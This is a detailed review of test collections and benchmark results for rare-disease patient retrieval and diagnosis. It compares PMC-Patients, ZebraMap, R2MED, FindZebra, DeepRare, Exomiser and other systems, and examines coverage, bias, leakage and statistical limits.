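Zhao and colleagues report that their patients are diverse, with diseases covering 4,031 of the 4,933 disease terms in Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the index that the US National Library of Medicine uses for articles. They also report that the patients' ages start in infancy, with half between 26 and 62, and are spread more evenly than in MIMIC-IV. They add that no single condition dominates, since the most common, lung cancer, accounts for less than 4% of patients.

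The claim about ages is well supported. Zhao and colleagues measured the spread of ages with entropy, which is higher when patients are distributed more evenly across ages. PMC-Patients scored 6.39 bits, equivalent to an even spread across about 84 ages, and MIMIC-IV scored 6.09 bits, equivalent to about 68. This difference is moderate, and it matters more that PMC-Patients includes children while MIMIC-IV does not.

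A disease heading counts as covered if even one patient falls under it, so the count of 4,031 covered headings is weaker evidence of broad coverage than it looks. The count uses only the 40,225 of 167,034 summaries (about a quarter) that come from articles with MeSH terms. If each of those summaries counted under a single heading, the average would be about ten patients per covered heading, and the less common headings would have far fewer. The remaining summaries may well contain diseases that the count missed, so 4,031 could be too low, but checking this would require indexing them.

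MeSH also includes common diseases such as hypertension and lung cancer. It has 4,933 disease headings, while Orphanet lists 6,527 rare diseases. Even if every MeSH heading were a rare disease, about 1,600 of Orphanet's diseases would have no heading of their own. Many rare diseases must therefore share a broader heading, which a test collection can cover with one patient who has a more familiar disease. A collection could cover every MeSH disease heading and still miss many of the diseases on Orphanet's list.

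Zhao and colleagues compared PMC-Patients' 81.7% coverage of MeSH with MIMIC-IV's 61.1% coverage of an older set of diagnosis codes and 17.3% coverage of a newer one. These percentages depend on how finely each system divides diseases. MIMIC-IV includes 16,464 of the newer set's 95,109 codes, four times the number of MeSH headings in PMC-Patients. A fair comparison would translate both collections into the same vocabulary.

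The 4% figure has a similar problem, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Hospital records list everything a patient has, so hypertension appears in most of them. Case reports cover the disease of interest and leave out the patient's hypertension. Some of the difference between 60% and 4% therefore comes from what doctors write down.

The test set is less diverse than the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues set aside 5,000 articles at random for testing, with about 5,900 patients. A disease with ten patients in the full collection has only about a 30% chance of having any among the test patients. The task of finding similar patients uses only about 2,800 of the test patients, because the others have no similar patient in the collection. A disease with a single published report can be part of that test only if a citation links the report to one about another disease.

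### What case reports distort

TREC and MIMIC lean towards common illness, while collections of case reports lean towards rare disease. When doctors do write up a common disease, it is often because it took an unusual course. In one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues ran their search on the case of a woman with signs of an infected bile duct. One of the reports it returned describes an inflamed gallbladder that bled into the bile ducts, which is an uncommon complication of a common disease.

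Authors also write more about conditions that are in the news. COVID-19 was the second most frequent condition in PMC-Patients because the collection ends in January 2022, after two years in which doctors everywhere were writing about the disease. Successful treatments are also easier to publish than failed ones. Zhao and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a doctor who searches for treatments will mostly find ones that worked. But the doctor will not learn how many other patients received the same treatment without benefit.

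Case reports are tidier than hospital records. The case summaries in PMC-Patients average 410 words, against 1,480 for discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. Case report authors already know the diagnosis and can choose the findings that led to it, while a doctor writing an admission note does not know which details will matter. One 2016 TREC case reads, in part, "94M with CAD s/p 4v-CABG, CHF, CRI presented with vfib arrest", which means that a 94-year-old man with coronary disease, a four-vessel heart bypass, heart failure and poor kidney function arrived after his heart had stopped pumping. Retrieval systems that handle well-edited prose can fail on text like this.

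PMC-Patients also includes only patients whose doctors published a report in English under an open licence. Patients in countries where doctors rarely publish, or publish in another language, are likely to be scarce. Zhao and colleagues report the ages and sexes of their patients but give no breakdown by country or ancestry in their article, so the size of this gap is unknown.

Despite their bias, case reports are good documents for clinical search. They made up 4% of the articles in the 2014 TREC collection but 20% of the ones physicians judged relevant, according to figures Roberts and colleagues took from one of the participating teams. The bias causes more trouble when researchers also use case reports as the test patients, because the patient descriptions and the documents then share the same style, selection and sometimes authors.

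### What ZebraMap adds

Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2025), in *ZebraMap*, started from a list of rare diseases instead of a pile of articles. They took 1,727 diseases from Orphanet and searched PubMed for case reports about each one. The result has 69,146 patients from 36,131 articles, along with 98,038 medical images. Every patient has a link to an Orphanet disease, so a researcher can count exactly which rare diseases are present and how many patients each has. PMC-Patients does not allow that, and neither do the TREC cases. (RareBench and the Phenopacket Store, two smaller collections, also consist of patients with rare diseases.)

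The 1,727 diseases are about a quarter of the Orphanet catalogue, and the patients are unevenly spread among them. Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2026), in *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset*, later divided the patients into training, validation and test sets. They kept all the patients from one article in the same set, so that a system could not be tested on a patient after seeing others, such as relatives, from the same article. The test set has 10,895 patients with 1,268 different diseases, leaving 459 diseases with no test patients. The training set has no patients for 263 of the diseases and only one to four for some others.

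ZebraMap has about nine test patients per disease on average. By the exact version of the rule of three, a system that diagnosed all nine correctly could still have a true failure rate of 28% for that disease. ZebraMap can therefore support conclusions about groups of rare diseases, but usually not about individual ones.

A language model did much of the work of preparing ZebraMap. It sorted each report into fields such as symptoms, tests, treatments and outcome, and it used published articles to write summaries for diseases whose descriptions in the source data were incomplete. Islam and colleagues marked the generated passages and recorded where they came from. They report 94.5% similarity between generated and human-written text, but that score measures overall likeness, so a summary that gave the wrong inheritance pattern for a disease could still score very high. ZebraMap also keeps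 the biases of case reports, whose weaknesses, according to Islam and colleagues, include publication bias, a lack of standard format and limited generalisability.

### Several kinds of diversity

The table sets the collections side by side.

| Collection | Patients | Where they come from | Diseases | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2014–2015 | 60 | Physicians' inventions, based on hospital records | Mostly common, about eight rare | Short, clean descriptions |
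| TREC 2016 | 30 | Intensive care in one Boston hospital | Mostly common, two rare | Real admission notes |
| MIMIC-IV | 146,000 | The same Boston hospital | Over 60% have hypertension | Long discharge summaries |
| DC3 | 31 | Another Boston hospital | Hard to diagnose, half of them infections | Notes in order of discovery |
| PMC-Patients | 167,034 | Open-access articles in English | Broad, none above 4% | Edited case reports |
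| ZebraMap | 69,146 | Case reports found through PubMed | 1,727 rare diseases | Case reports sorted into fields by a language model |

A test collection can be diverse in at least six ways: the diseases, how each disease presents, the patients' ages, their ancestry, the hospitals that treated them and the type of record. A collection that is broad in one way may be narrow in another. Among the collections whose rare diseases can be counted, ZebraMap covers by far the most, but all of its text comes from published case reports. MIMIC has the kind of text that a system used in a hospital would have to read, but it comes from one hospital and includes no children. Leaving out children matters especially for rare diseases, because about 70% of them first appear in childhood, according to an estimate cited by Islam and colleagues. Ancestry is the hardest to judge, because the TREC descriptions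 almost never mention it and the published account of PMC-Patients gives no figures for it.

Test collections can cover a wide range of ages, diseases and note types and still lack particular combinations of them. One example is a six-year-old with MYH9 disease in an emergency department, whose hurried note mentions bruising but not hearing. PMC-Patients or ZebraMap may well include a child with this disease, but in a finished account whose author already knows why the hearing test matters. MIMIC has hurried notes but no six-year-olds. A system could therefore do well on all of these collections without being tested on a patient like this one.

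Pooling the collections does not solve the problem by itself. *Open Patients* combines the clinical track's 90 TREC cases with 125 from another TREC track, 12,893 questions from the US medical licensing exam and all 167,034 summaries from PMC-Patients. If a researcher reported one average score for the whole pool, published case reports would account for 93% of its weight and the clinical track's cases for 0.05%. The 30 real admission notes from 2016 would have almost no effect on the average.

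## Retrieval experiments on larger and more varied collections

PMC-Patients has thousands of test patients, enough to compare search methods without much sampling error. Zhao and colleagues tried eight methods on its two tasks, finding relevant articles and finding similar patients. Other researchers have since run some of the same methods on collections with different questions, documents and labels. The results show how well methods that succeed on one collection do on others, but almost none separate rare diseases from common ones.

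### How the methods work

BM25 scores a document by adding up a weight for each word it shares with the patient's description. If n of N documents contain a word, the usual weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). Among 155,200 patient summaries, a word that appears in 20 has a weight of about 8.9, and a word that appears in half has about 0.7. Each repetition of a word within a document adds less to the score. At the standard settings, which Zhao and colleagues used, a word that appears ten times in a document of average length adds only about twice as much as a word that appears once.

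The high weight on uncommon words suits rare diseases when both texts contain the same one, such as the name of a gene.

A dense retriever uses a neural network, called an embedding model, to turn each text into a list of numbers. It compares two texts by multiplying their lists position by position and adding up the results. With lists of only two numbers, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) score 0.74, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 0.18. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. Zhao and colleagues first tried two existing embedding models without further training. These were bge-base, a general-purpose model, and MedCPT, a biomedical model trained on PubMed search logs.

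They then fine-tuned three more models, which means that they continued the models' training on PMC-Patients itself. At each step, the model scored a patient against one labelled match and several non-matches. If s⁺ is the match's score and each s⁻ is the score of a non-match, the training reduces

−log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ),

which gets smaller as the match pulls ahead of the others. The non-matches were the matches of other patients in the same training batch. Two patients picked at random usually have very different illnesses, so this training probably teaches a model to tell kidney disease from a broken hip better than it teaches it to tell MYH9 disease from Alport syndrome.

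The last method, reciprocal rank fusion, merges the rankings of several retrievers. It ignores their scores, which are on different scales, and uses only each document's position:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d)),

where r(d) is the document's rank in one retriever's list, k is a constant, and the sum runs over the retrievers. Suppose three retrievers rank report A 1st, 20th and 20th, and all three rank report B 8th. With k = 5, A scores 1/6 + 2/25 = 0.247 and B scores 3/13 = 0.231, so A comes out ahead. With k = 100, A scores 1/101 + 2/120 = 0.0266 and B scores 3/108 = 0.0278, so B does. A small k favours a report that one retriever puts at the top, and a large k favours a report that all of them rank fairly well.

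Zhao and colleagues chose k on a separate set of patients. The best value was 5 for finding similar patients and 100 for finding articles. For both tasks, the best mixture combined BM25 with two of the fine-tuned models.

### Results on PMC-Patients

The scores in the table are out of 100. MRR is mean reciprocal rank, and recall is the share of labelled matches that appear in the first 1,000 results.

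| Method | Articles: MRR | Articles: recall | Similar patients: MRR | Similar patients: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 69.7 |
| bge-base, untuned | 15.9 | 30.4 | 16.2 | 68.9 |
| MedCPT, untuned | 13.1 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 60.2 |
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | 19.8 | 46.2 | 19.4 | 79.4 |
| BioLinkBERT, fine-tuned | 19.1 | 45.8 | 21.2 | 80.5 |
| SPECTER, fine-tuned | 17.9 | 42.5 | 15.1 | 73.0 |
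| Fusion | 29.9 | 49.5 | 27.8 | 85.1 |

BM25 had the highest MRR of any single method for finding similar patients. The fine-tuned models found more of the matches within a long list of results, especially for articles, where PubMedBERT's recall was more than twice BM25's. Fusion scored highest on every measure, and its MRR was 50% higher than the best single method's on articles and about 20% higher on similar patients.

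Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. Reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. The 95% interval around each similar-patient MRR, based on about 2,800 patients, therefore extends at most about 2 points either side. With 30 patients, it could extend up to 18 points.

Even the best scores are modest. Fusion returned, on average, fewer than one labelled match among its first ten patients. This is partly because the test patients have only 2.7 labelled matches each on average, so a perfect system's precision at 10 could not exceed 27%.

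An MRR of 22.9 could also come from very different patterns of success. A system would score about that if it always put the first match in fourth or fifth place, or if it put a match first for 23% of patients and found nothing for the rest. If those 23% all had fairly well-known diseases, the average would not show it.

### Models that do well elsewhere

MedCPT had set records on other biomedical search tests, but on PMC-Patients it did worse than BM25 on every measure in the table. This may be because PubMed searches are usually a few words long, while the patient summaries average 410 words. The general-purpose bge-base also had a lower MRR than BM25 on both tasks.

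In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in MedCPT. They used a language model to turn published case reports into 639 questions about what to do next for a patient. A second language model changed details such as the patient's age and the medical wording so that the questions would not simply repeat the reports, and physicians then checked every question. BM25 ranked the original report first among 53,617 for 56.0% of the questions, and MedCPT did so for 20.8%.

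Some of the gap between BM25 and embedding models comes from the length of the texts. Many embedding models can process only about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. When Lee and colleagues cut each text off at that limit, bge-base ranked the right report first for only 30.2% of questions. When they split the texts into overlapping chunks and scored each report by its best chunk, the same model reached 53.8%, nearly as good as BM25. MedCPT improved only from 18.0% to 20.8%.

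Zhao and colleagues also cut off texts that were too long, so bge-base might have done better on PMC-Patients if the texts had been split into chunks. The gain would probably have been smaller than for Lee and colleagues, because the reports they searched average 2,730 tokens, several times the length of a PMC-Patients summary.

The order of the methods reverses on short questions. In *CURE*, Athar Sheikh, Buades Marcos and colleagues (2025) had doctors and nurses write 2,000 questions of the kind they would look up at work, such as how to treat a nerve injury after a facelift. The questions averaged 12 words. BM25 scored 35.5 out of 100 on nDCG over the first ten results. MedEmbed, a medical embedding model, scored 51.5, and NV-Embed-v2, a much larger general model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.1.

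Larger retrieval models seem to do better with patient descriptions too. *R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 retrievers on 876 queries in eight datasets, two of which involve finding patients with the same diagnosis. On the dataset drawn from PMC-Patients, NV-Embed-v2 had the best score, 39.9, against 21.7 for BM25 and 14.6 for MedCPT. On the other, which uses records from a medical consultation website, NV-Embed-v2 scored 14.8 and came tenth. Its result on the first dataset was therefore a poor guide to its result on the second, though both involve the same task.

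BM25 is the best single method in one collection and far behind in another, depending on how people write the queries and documents. This weakens the idea that BM25 should perform equally well everywhere because it learns nothing about any disease. These averages can't show whether its performance also varies with the rarity of the disease.

Raw scores are even harder to compare across collections. A smaller version of the PMC-Patients dataset in R2MED, hakari-bench's *NanoR2MED / NanoR2MEDPMCClinical*, keeps the same 114 queries but has 10,000 documents instead of about 60,400. BM25 scores 39.3 on it, compared with 21.7 on the full set, because there are fewer wrong documents to rank above the right ones.

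Training on the task itself often closes the gap, as it did on PMC-Patients. On *CliniQ* (2025), a benchmark for searching hospital records, BM25 does poorly when the search covers one patient's notes but is a strong baseline when it covers many patients. *DR.EHR* (2025) describes a 110-million-parameter model, trained for this kind of search, that beat general models more than 60 times its size. But fine-tuning relies on examples, which are scarcest for the rarest diseases.

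### What the citation labels measure

To check the citation labels in PMC-Patients, Zhao and colleagues used BM25 to find the top five articles and the top five patients for each of 604 test patients, giving more than 3,000 pairs of each kind for people to judge. The judges recorded whether each article could help with diagnosis, tests or treatment, and whether the patients in each pair had similar clinical features, outcomes and exposures.

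Pairs with a citation label got significantly higher ratings than pairs without one, and the judges considered almost all of the labelled pairs relevant or similar. A citation is therefore good evidence of a real match. But most of the 3,000 pairs must have had no citation label, since BM25's precision on the test set suggests that at most about 130 of the patient pairs and 230 of the article pairs had one.

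The check is less informative about matches that the labels miss. Two doctors might describe patients with the same rare disease without knowing of each other's reports, and a system that connected them would get no credit. BM25 also picked the pairs for the judges, so they never saw matches that share few words. Athar Sheikh and colleagues list citation-based relevance as a weakness of several other test sets. Their own labels came from clinicians and a language model, and agreement with two human judges on a sample was fairly high (kappa 0.69).

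Zhang and colleagues matched patients by diagnosis instead of by citations. They used a language model to extract each diagnosis and grade the candidate matches, and then medical reviewers checked the data. BM25 still beat MedCPT on PMC-Patients cases under these labels, so MedCPT's poor result doesn't depend on using citations as labels.

Because of missing labels, the similar-patient test also covers only about 2,800 of the 5,900 test patients. Some of the rest were probably excluded because the reports their doctors cited were not open access. Others may have conditions so unusual that no earlier report in the collection resembled theirs. Zhao and colleagues did not analyse who was excluded, but if these inferences are right, the test leaves out many of the patients for whom a search is hardest. Its average score would then reflect patients whose doctors had already found a comparable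 case.

Nearly every report cites something, so all 5,900 patients remain in the article task, even if the cited articles have little to do with the disease. Zhao and colleagues give only overall averages for each task, not results by disease rarity.

### Two rare diseases with different results

FindZebra is a search engine for rare diseases. Its main index contains articles from Orphanet, Wikipedia and OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. Liévin, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *FindZebra online search delving into rare disease case reports*, added case reports and tested the search on patients with Fabry or Gaucher disease, two inherited disorders in which the body cannot break down certain fats. Fabry disease damages the kidneys, heart and blood vessels. Gaucher disease can enlarge the liver and spleen and, in some forms, affects the brain. The patients came from surveys owned by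 Takeda, a drug company that employed several of the authors.

In the first of the search's two steps, the doctor searches the main index for a diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues tested this step using records from 4,484 Fabry patients and 1,095 Gaucher patients. The correct disease was among the first ten results for 68.4% of Fabry patients but only 21.7% of Gaucher patients, a gap too large to be due to chance with so many patients.

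In the second step, the doctor already suspects the disease and looks for reports of similar patients. A neural network marks the age, sex, symptoms, genetic findings and other details in each report, and the search then combines separate BM25 scores for each kind of detail. Two experts, both co-authors of the study, rated the top three reports for 20 patients with each disease. The researchers chose patients with unusual symptoms and kept the higher of the two ratings.

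On a scale of one to five, 53 of the 60 reports for Fabry patients scored at least three, compared with 8 of the 60 for Gaucher patients. Using the higher rating instead of the average makes both results look better, but it cannot explain the difference between them.

The amount of literature does not explain the difference either, since the index had 803 articles on Fabry disease and 883 on Gaucher disease. The experts' comments suggest other reasons. In 18 cases, a report about a Gaucher patient shared some words with the query but described a very different illness. BM25 treats each symptom separately, so a few rare words can outweigh the rest of the description. Gaucher disease also takes several forms, from a fatal disease of newborns to one that some people never notice, so a chance match is more likely to describe the wrong form. In Fabry disease, a patient's age and sex better predict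 how the illness will develop, because the gene is on the X chromosome.

The experts marked 11 Gaucher reports as out of date, compared with two Fabry reports, because treatment for Gaucher disease has changed so much. Liévin and colleagues responded by adding a filter for publication date. Treatment may also help explain the poor first-step result. It can reverse the signs that would point a search towards Gaucher disease, and 82% of the Gaucher patients were receiving treatment, compared with 56% of the Fabry patients.

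This is direct evidence that a system's performance varies from one disease to another, even between two rare inherited diseases with similar amounts of published material. An average over both would not accurately describe performance on either, and rarity alone would not have predicted which disease the system would handle worse.

### The limit on later steps

Many diagnostic systems use a retriever to pick a short list of possible diseases and a language model to reorder it. The language model cannot choose a disease that is not on the list, so the system's final Recall@1 cannot exceed the retriever's recall for the whole list.

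*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit on 1,122 rare-disease patients from RareBench. The system takes a patient's phenotype terms (standard codes for signs and symptoms) and scores diseases through the genes linked to those terms. It then passes the 30 highest-scoring diseases to Gemma 4 26B, a language model that runs on the hospital's own computer. The right disease was among the 30 for 69.7% of patients. For the other 340 patients (30%), the language model never received the right disease, so better reasoning could not have helped.

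| Position of the right disease on the retriever's list | Patients | Right disease first after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 255 | 220 |
| 2nd to 5th | 214 | 113 |
| 6th to 10th | 152 | 48 |
| 11th to 30th | 161 | 15 |
| Not in the first 30 | 340 | 0 |

Reordering the retrieved diseases with a language model raised Recall@1 from 22.7% to 35.3%. Most of the gain came from patients whose correct disease was already near the top of the list, and the model also moved 35 correct answers out of first place. The retriever found the correct disease for 782 patients, about 70% of the total, and the language model ranked it first for about 51% of those patients. Recall@1 after reordering is the product of these two rates.

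A longer list is more likely to include the right disease, but it also gives the second stage more wrong answers to choose from. When Chen increased the list from 30 diseases to 50, the share of patients whose list included the right disease rose from 70% to 76%, but Recall@1 stayed at about 35%. Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenBioLLM, a medical language model that can read only about 8,000 tokens, fell from 63.1% with one retrieved report to 47.6% with three.

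This limit comes from the retriever rather than the patients. LIRICAL, an older tool, calculates how much more likely a patient's signs are with each disease than without it. It ranked the right disease in its top 30 for 183 of the 340 patients that Chen's retriever missed, and first for 35 of them. Together, the two lists would have included the right disease for 965 patients, or 86%, though Chen did not test this combination. Part of the problem was the retriever's scoring formula, which penalised genes that cause many diseases. When Chen removed the penalty, Recall@1 reached 36.3% without any language model.

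These figures may overstate both tools' performance. RareBench includes 370 patients from case reports that LIRICAL's developers used to validate their tool. For 199 of them, the disease descriptions that the tools consult cite the article about that patient, a form of data leakage. Chen's retriever ranked the right disease in its top 30 for 79.9% of those 199 patients and 55.0% of the other 171. Chen also counted a closely related disease as correct. Under strict matching, Recall@1 after reordering was 25.6%.

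Retrieval limits a language model's free-form answers less strictly, because the model can sometimes answer from memory. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of the questions correctly without any reports, 82.2% with the top five reports from the best retriever, and 89.8% with the original report. Better retrieval could therefore have added up to about 8 points, and the errors that remained with the original report came from how the model used it. The most common error was answering a slightly different question, for instance by adding treatments that the report did not recommend.

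*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a language model the records of the five most similar patients. The researchers tried three retrievers in case a weak one was hiding a benefit, but the model's predictions did not improve.

A language model can also help at the start of a search by guessing an answer, which is added to the query. On R2MED, this raised BM25's average score from 15.1 to 37.7 when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the guess. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieval was better with models that guessed more accurately. The technique probably helps least with diseases the model doesn't know, since a wrong guess directs the search to the wrong disease, but they did not compare results by disease rarity.

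### What recent benchmarks report

The newer collections are larger than TREC's and have more varied questions, but their results are grouped by factors other than how common the disease is.

| Collection | Test cases | What counts as a correct result | How the results are divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-Patients, Zhao and colleagues | 5,900 patients, of whom 2,800 have similar patients | Citation between reports | By task |
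| FindZebra, Liévin and colleagues | 40 patients in the expert review | Expert rating | By disease, for two diseases |
| R2MED, Zhang and colleagues | 876 queries | Same diagnosis, or support for the answer | By dataset |
| CURE, Athar Sheikh and colleagues | 2,000 questions | Clinicians' and a language model's labels | By language of the question |
| OGCaReBench, Lee and colleagues | 639 questions | The original case report | By medical specialty |

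CURE has 200 questions in each of ten specialties, including genetics, so it may contain many questions about rare diseases. Athar Sheikh and colleagues warn that success in one specialty may not carry over to another, and they want to add more specialties. R2MED covers 12 body systems, but each includes both common and rare diseases, so this range doesn't show how many rare diseases it covers.

In *When Cases Get Rare*, "rare" refers to unusual clinical situations rather than rare diseases, so the paper does not fill this gap. Lee and colleagues selected recent reports with few citations, which they took as a sign that the situation was unusual. They then discarded reports that only applied standard care to a rare disease, such as MYH9 disease, because the answers would be too easy. The questions are therefore about departures from the usual guidelines, which can happen in common diseases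 too.

Even by specialty, some groups of questions are small. GPT-5.2 without retrieval answered 23.5% of the neurology questions correctly, compared with 56.7% in internal medicine, but that was four of only 17 neurology questions. Paediatrics, where many rare diseases first appear, had 14 questions.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) automatically generates new questions from the records of hospital patients with complex illnesses, which makes it harder for answers to leak into a model's training data. *MedHEB* (2026) has 107 tasks involving medical text and images, and reports separate results for 11 tasks from held-out sources. It also measures how evenly a model performs across types of search by dividing the standard deviation of its scores by their average. The same calculation would work for diseases grouped by prevalence. A model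 that scored 60 on common diseases, 50 on rare ones and 10 on ultra-rare ones would get about 0.54, while a model with equal scores on all three would get 0.

*Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) also averages its results across datasets, which hides such differences. It tests its models on CURE and six other medical datasets, including one on COVID-19 and one on nutrition, so a model could improve the average without getting better at finding rare diseases.

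Prevalence would be easier to add to some of these collections than to others. Each of the 243 similar-patient queries in R2MED already has a diagnosis, so researchers could look up the diseases in Orphanet's catalogue and report scores by prevalence band. If the queries were spread evenly over five bands, each band would have about 49, enough to detect a very large difference between bands but not a moderate one.

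## The same systems on different test sets and at different levels of rarity

The retrieval benchmarks group their scores by task, language or medical specialty. Studies that ask a language model to name the disease give better evidence about rarity, because each patient has a confirmed diagnosis whose prevalence researchers can look up. Their usual score, Recall@1, varies widely between sets of patients, even for the same system.

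### Nineteen results and two test sets

Nguyen and colleagues searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to February 2026 and kept 15. Four of these tested a system both with and without extra help, which gave 19 results in all. The total of 39,529 cases includes about 10,000 patients twice, because those four studies tested both versions on the same patients.

The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%), and individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%. I², the share of variation between results beyond what sampling error would produce, was 99.6%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the pooled figure as a summary of very different evaluations and advise against using it to predict performance in a clinic.

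The test set made more difference than the type of model, the extra help or the form of the patient description. Pooled Recall@1 was 52.0% across six results on RareBench and 21.7% across two on the Phenopacket Store.

RareBench combines several groups of patients. One group, RAMEDIS, has 624 patients with 74 diseases. Scientists uploaded these patients' details to a shared database. Another group is LIRICAL's 370 patients with 252 diseases. Two smaller groups come from Germany and Canada.

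The Phenopacket Store is a collection of phenopackets, which are standard computer-readable records of single patients. Experts make each record from a published report, listing phenotype terms for the signs the patient had and sometimes for signs doctors looked for but did not find. The record also gives the confirmed diagnosis. The collection keeps growing, from 5,213 patients in the version one study used to 10,374 in a later version.

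Using Orphanet's prevalence data, Nguyen and colleagues classed 52.8% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store as ultra-rare, compared with 29.3% of those in RareBench. They suggest that this difference may partly explain the gap in scores.

### Does rarity explain the gap?

The comparison between test sets was post hoc. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to compare systems with and without help, and systems that read free text with systems that read phenotype terms. Neither comparison explained the spread, so they then compared the test sets. The gap between the sets is too large to be chance, but the sets differ in more than rarity.

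Part of the gap between the two test sets may also come from extra help given to some systems. Both Phenopacket Store results come from language models working alone, GPT-4o (19.9%) and o1-preview (23.6%), tested on patients from the same pool. Two of the six RareBench results, 55.9% and 82.0%, appear to come from systems with extra help, and the other four average about 44%. Comparing only the models working alone shrinks the gap from 30 points to about 22.

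The share of ultra-rare diseases is uncertain too. Nguyen and colleagues could match only 49.1% of the Phenopacket Store's 694 diseases to Orphanet. If the 52.8% describes only the matched diseases, the share for the whole set could be anywhere from 26% to 77%. RareBench had a match for about 91% of its diseases, so its share is between 27% and 36%. Diseases missing from Orphanet are often newly described and probably very rare, so the Phenopacket Store's share is probably towards the upper end of its range.

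The table gives their figures for six sets, two of which are parts of RareBench. The last column covers language models without extra help.

| Test set | Ultra-rare diseases | Cases per disease | Recall@1, models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RAMEDIS (part of RareBench) | about 5% | 8.4 | 35.5–42.5% |
| RareBench as a whole | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
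| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| LIRICAL patients (part of RareBench) | about 45% | 1.5 | 25.7–38.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

Scores tend to fall as the ultra-rare share rises. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a line through results like these and found a drop of 5.8 points for every 10-point rise in the share, which accounted for 55% of the variation. On that line, going from RareBench's share to the Phenopacket Store's would lower Recall@1 by about 14 points. Even if rarity caused the whole trend, it would explain about half of the 30-point gap.

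Some pairs of test sets don't fit the trend. MAC Medline, a set of case reports published after 2022, has about the same share of ultra-rare cases as RareBench, but the best unaided model reached 19.7% on it, against 46.0% on RareBench. The LIRICAL patients include a much larger share of ultra-rare cases than MAC Medline, yet models did better on them.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that test sets with several cases per disease, or with well-described diseases, are easier. MAC Medline has 302 cases of 301 diseases, so recognising any one disease adds little to a system's score. In RAMEDIS, a system that recognises one disease may get eight or more cases right. But the Phenopacket Store also has many cases per disease, and systems get some of their lowest scores on it, so the number of cases per disease can't be the whole explanation. Which diseases have the most cases probably matters too.

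### DeepRare's range of scores

When one system is tested on several sets, differences between systems can't explain differences in the results. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, February 2026) describes DeepRare, in which a language model coordinates more than 40 tools and sources of medical knowledge. A doctor can enter free text, phenotype terms or genetic test results, and DeepRare returns a ranked list of diseases with an explanation linking each one to evidence. According to Global Genes, a rare-disease advocacy organisation, the system also rechecks its answers to reduce overconfident wrong guesses. It chooses among 3,134 diseases, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

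With phenotype terms as input, DeepRare's average Recall@1 was 57.18%, about 24 percentage points above the next best method. Nguyen and colleagues report approximately 25.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the language model inside DeepRare, when used alone.

That average combines very different results. Among seven public sets, DeepRare's Recall@1 was 73% on RAMEDIS and 29% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a set of 355 diseases named after the Boston hospital records. It was 70% on MME, the Canadian group in RareBench, and 56% on the LIRICAL patients. MME and the LIRICAL patients have the same median prevalence, 0.5 per million, so something else must explain the 14-point difference. Chance may be part of it, because MME is small.

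DeepRare's developers also asked ten rare-disease specialists to check its references. Three specialists reviewed each of 180 randomly chosen cases, and they gave the references an average accuracy score of 95.4%. This supports the claim that doctors can trace DeepRare's reasoning. The score doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, because a list of diseases can have accurate references and still rank the wrong disease first.

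DeepRare reportedly diagnosed every patient correctly for 1,013 diseases. According to Global Genes, the whole evaluation covered 6,401 cases of 2,919 diseases, or about 2.2 cases per disease. If a disease has only two test patients, diagnosing both correctly is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Chance alone would produce about as many perfect scores. Suppose each of the 2,919 diseases had two patients, and DeepRare had a 57% chance of being right about each patient, whatever the disease. It would get both patients right for 0.57², or 32%, of the diseases, which is about 950, and both wrong for about 540. In real test sets the number of patients varies by disease, and a disease with only one patient would get a perfect score 57% of the time. About 1,000 perfect scores would therefore be expected even if DeepRare were no better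 on those diseases than on the others, so the scores don't show which diseases doctors could rely on it to diagnose.

### Language models and Exomiser

Exomiser, an older program that many diagnostic laboratories use, compares a patient's phenotype terms with stored descriptions of known genetic diseases, and it can also use the patient's DNA sequence. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared it with seven language models in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy of traditional decision support tools*. They used 5,213 patients from the Phenopacket Store, who came from 726 publications and covered 378 diseases. Exomiser ran without DNA data, and the language models received the same phenotype terms in a short text with the patient's age and sex.

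Scoring a language model's answers is harder than scoring Exomiser's, because the model writes disease names in its own words. In an earlier study that Reese and colleagues cite, two people scoring a model's answers to 80 hospital cases agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese and colleagues instead used software to match each answer to an entry in Mondo, a standard catalogue of diseases, and it found a match for 94% of them. They also accepted the parent category of the correct disease, so "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as correct for a patient with type 2, because nobody could tell the types apart without genetic data.

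| Correct diagnosis among the first | Exomiser | o1-preview, the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 suggestion | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| 3 suggestions | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| 10 suggestions | 58.5% | 36.8% |

Exomiser's lead held whether patients had many recorded signs or few, and across heart, nerve and immune problems. With 5,213 patients, the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

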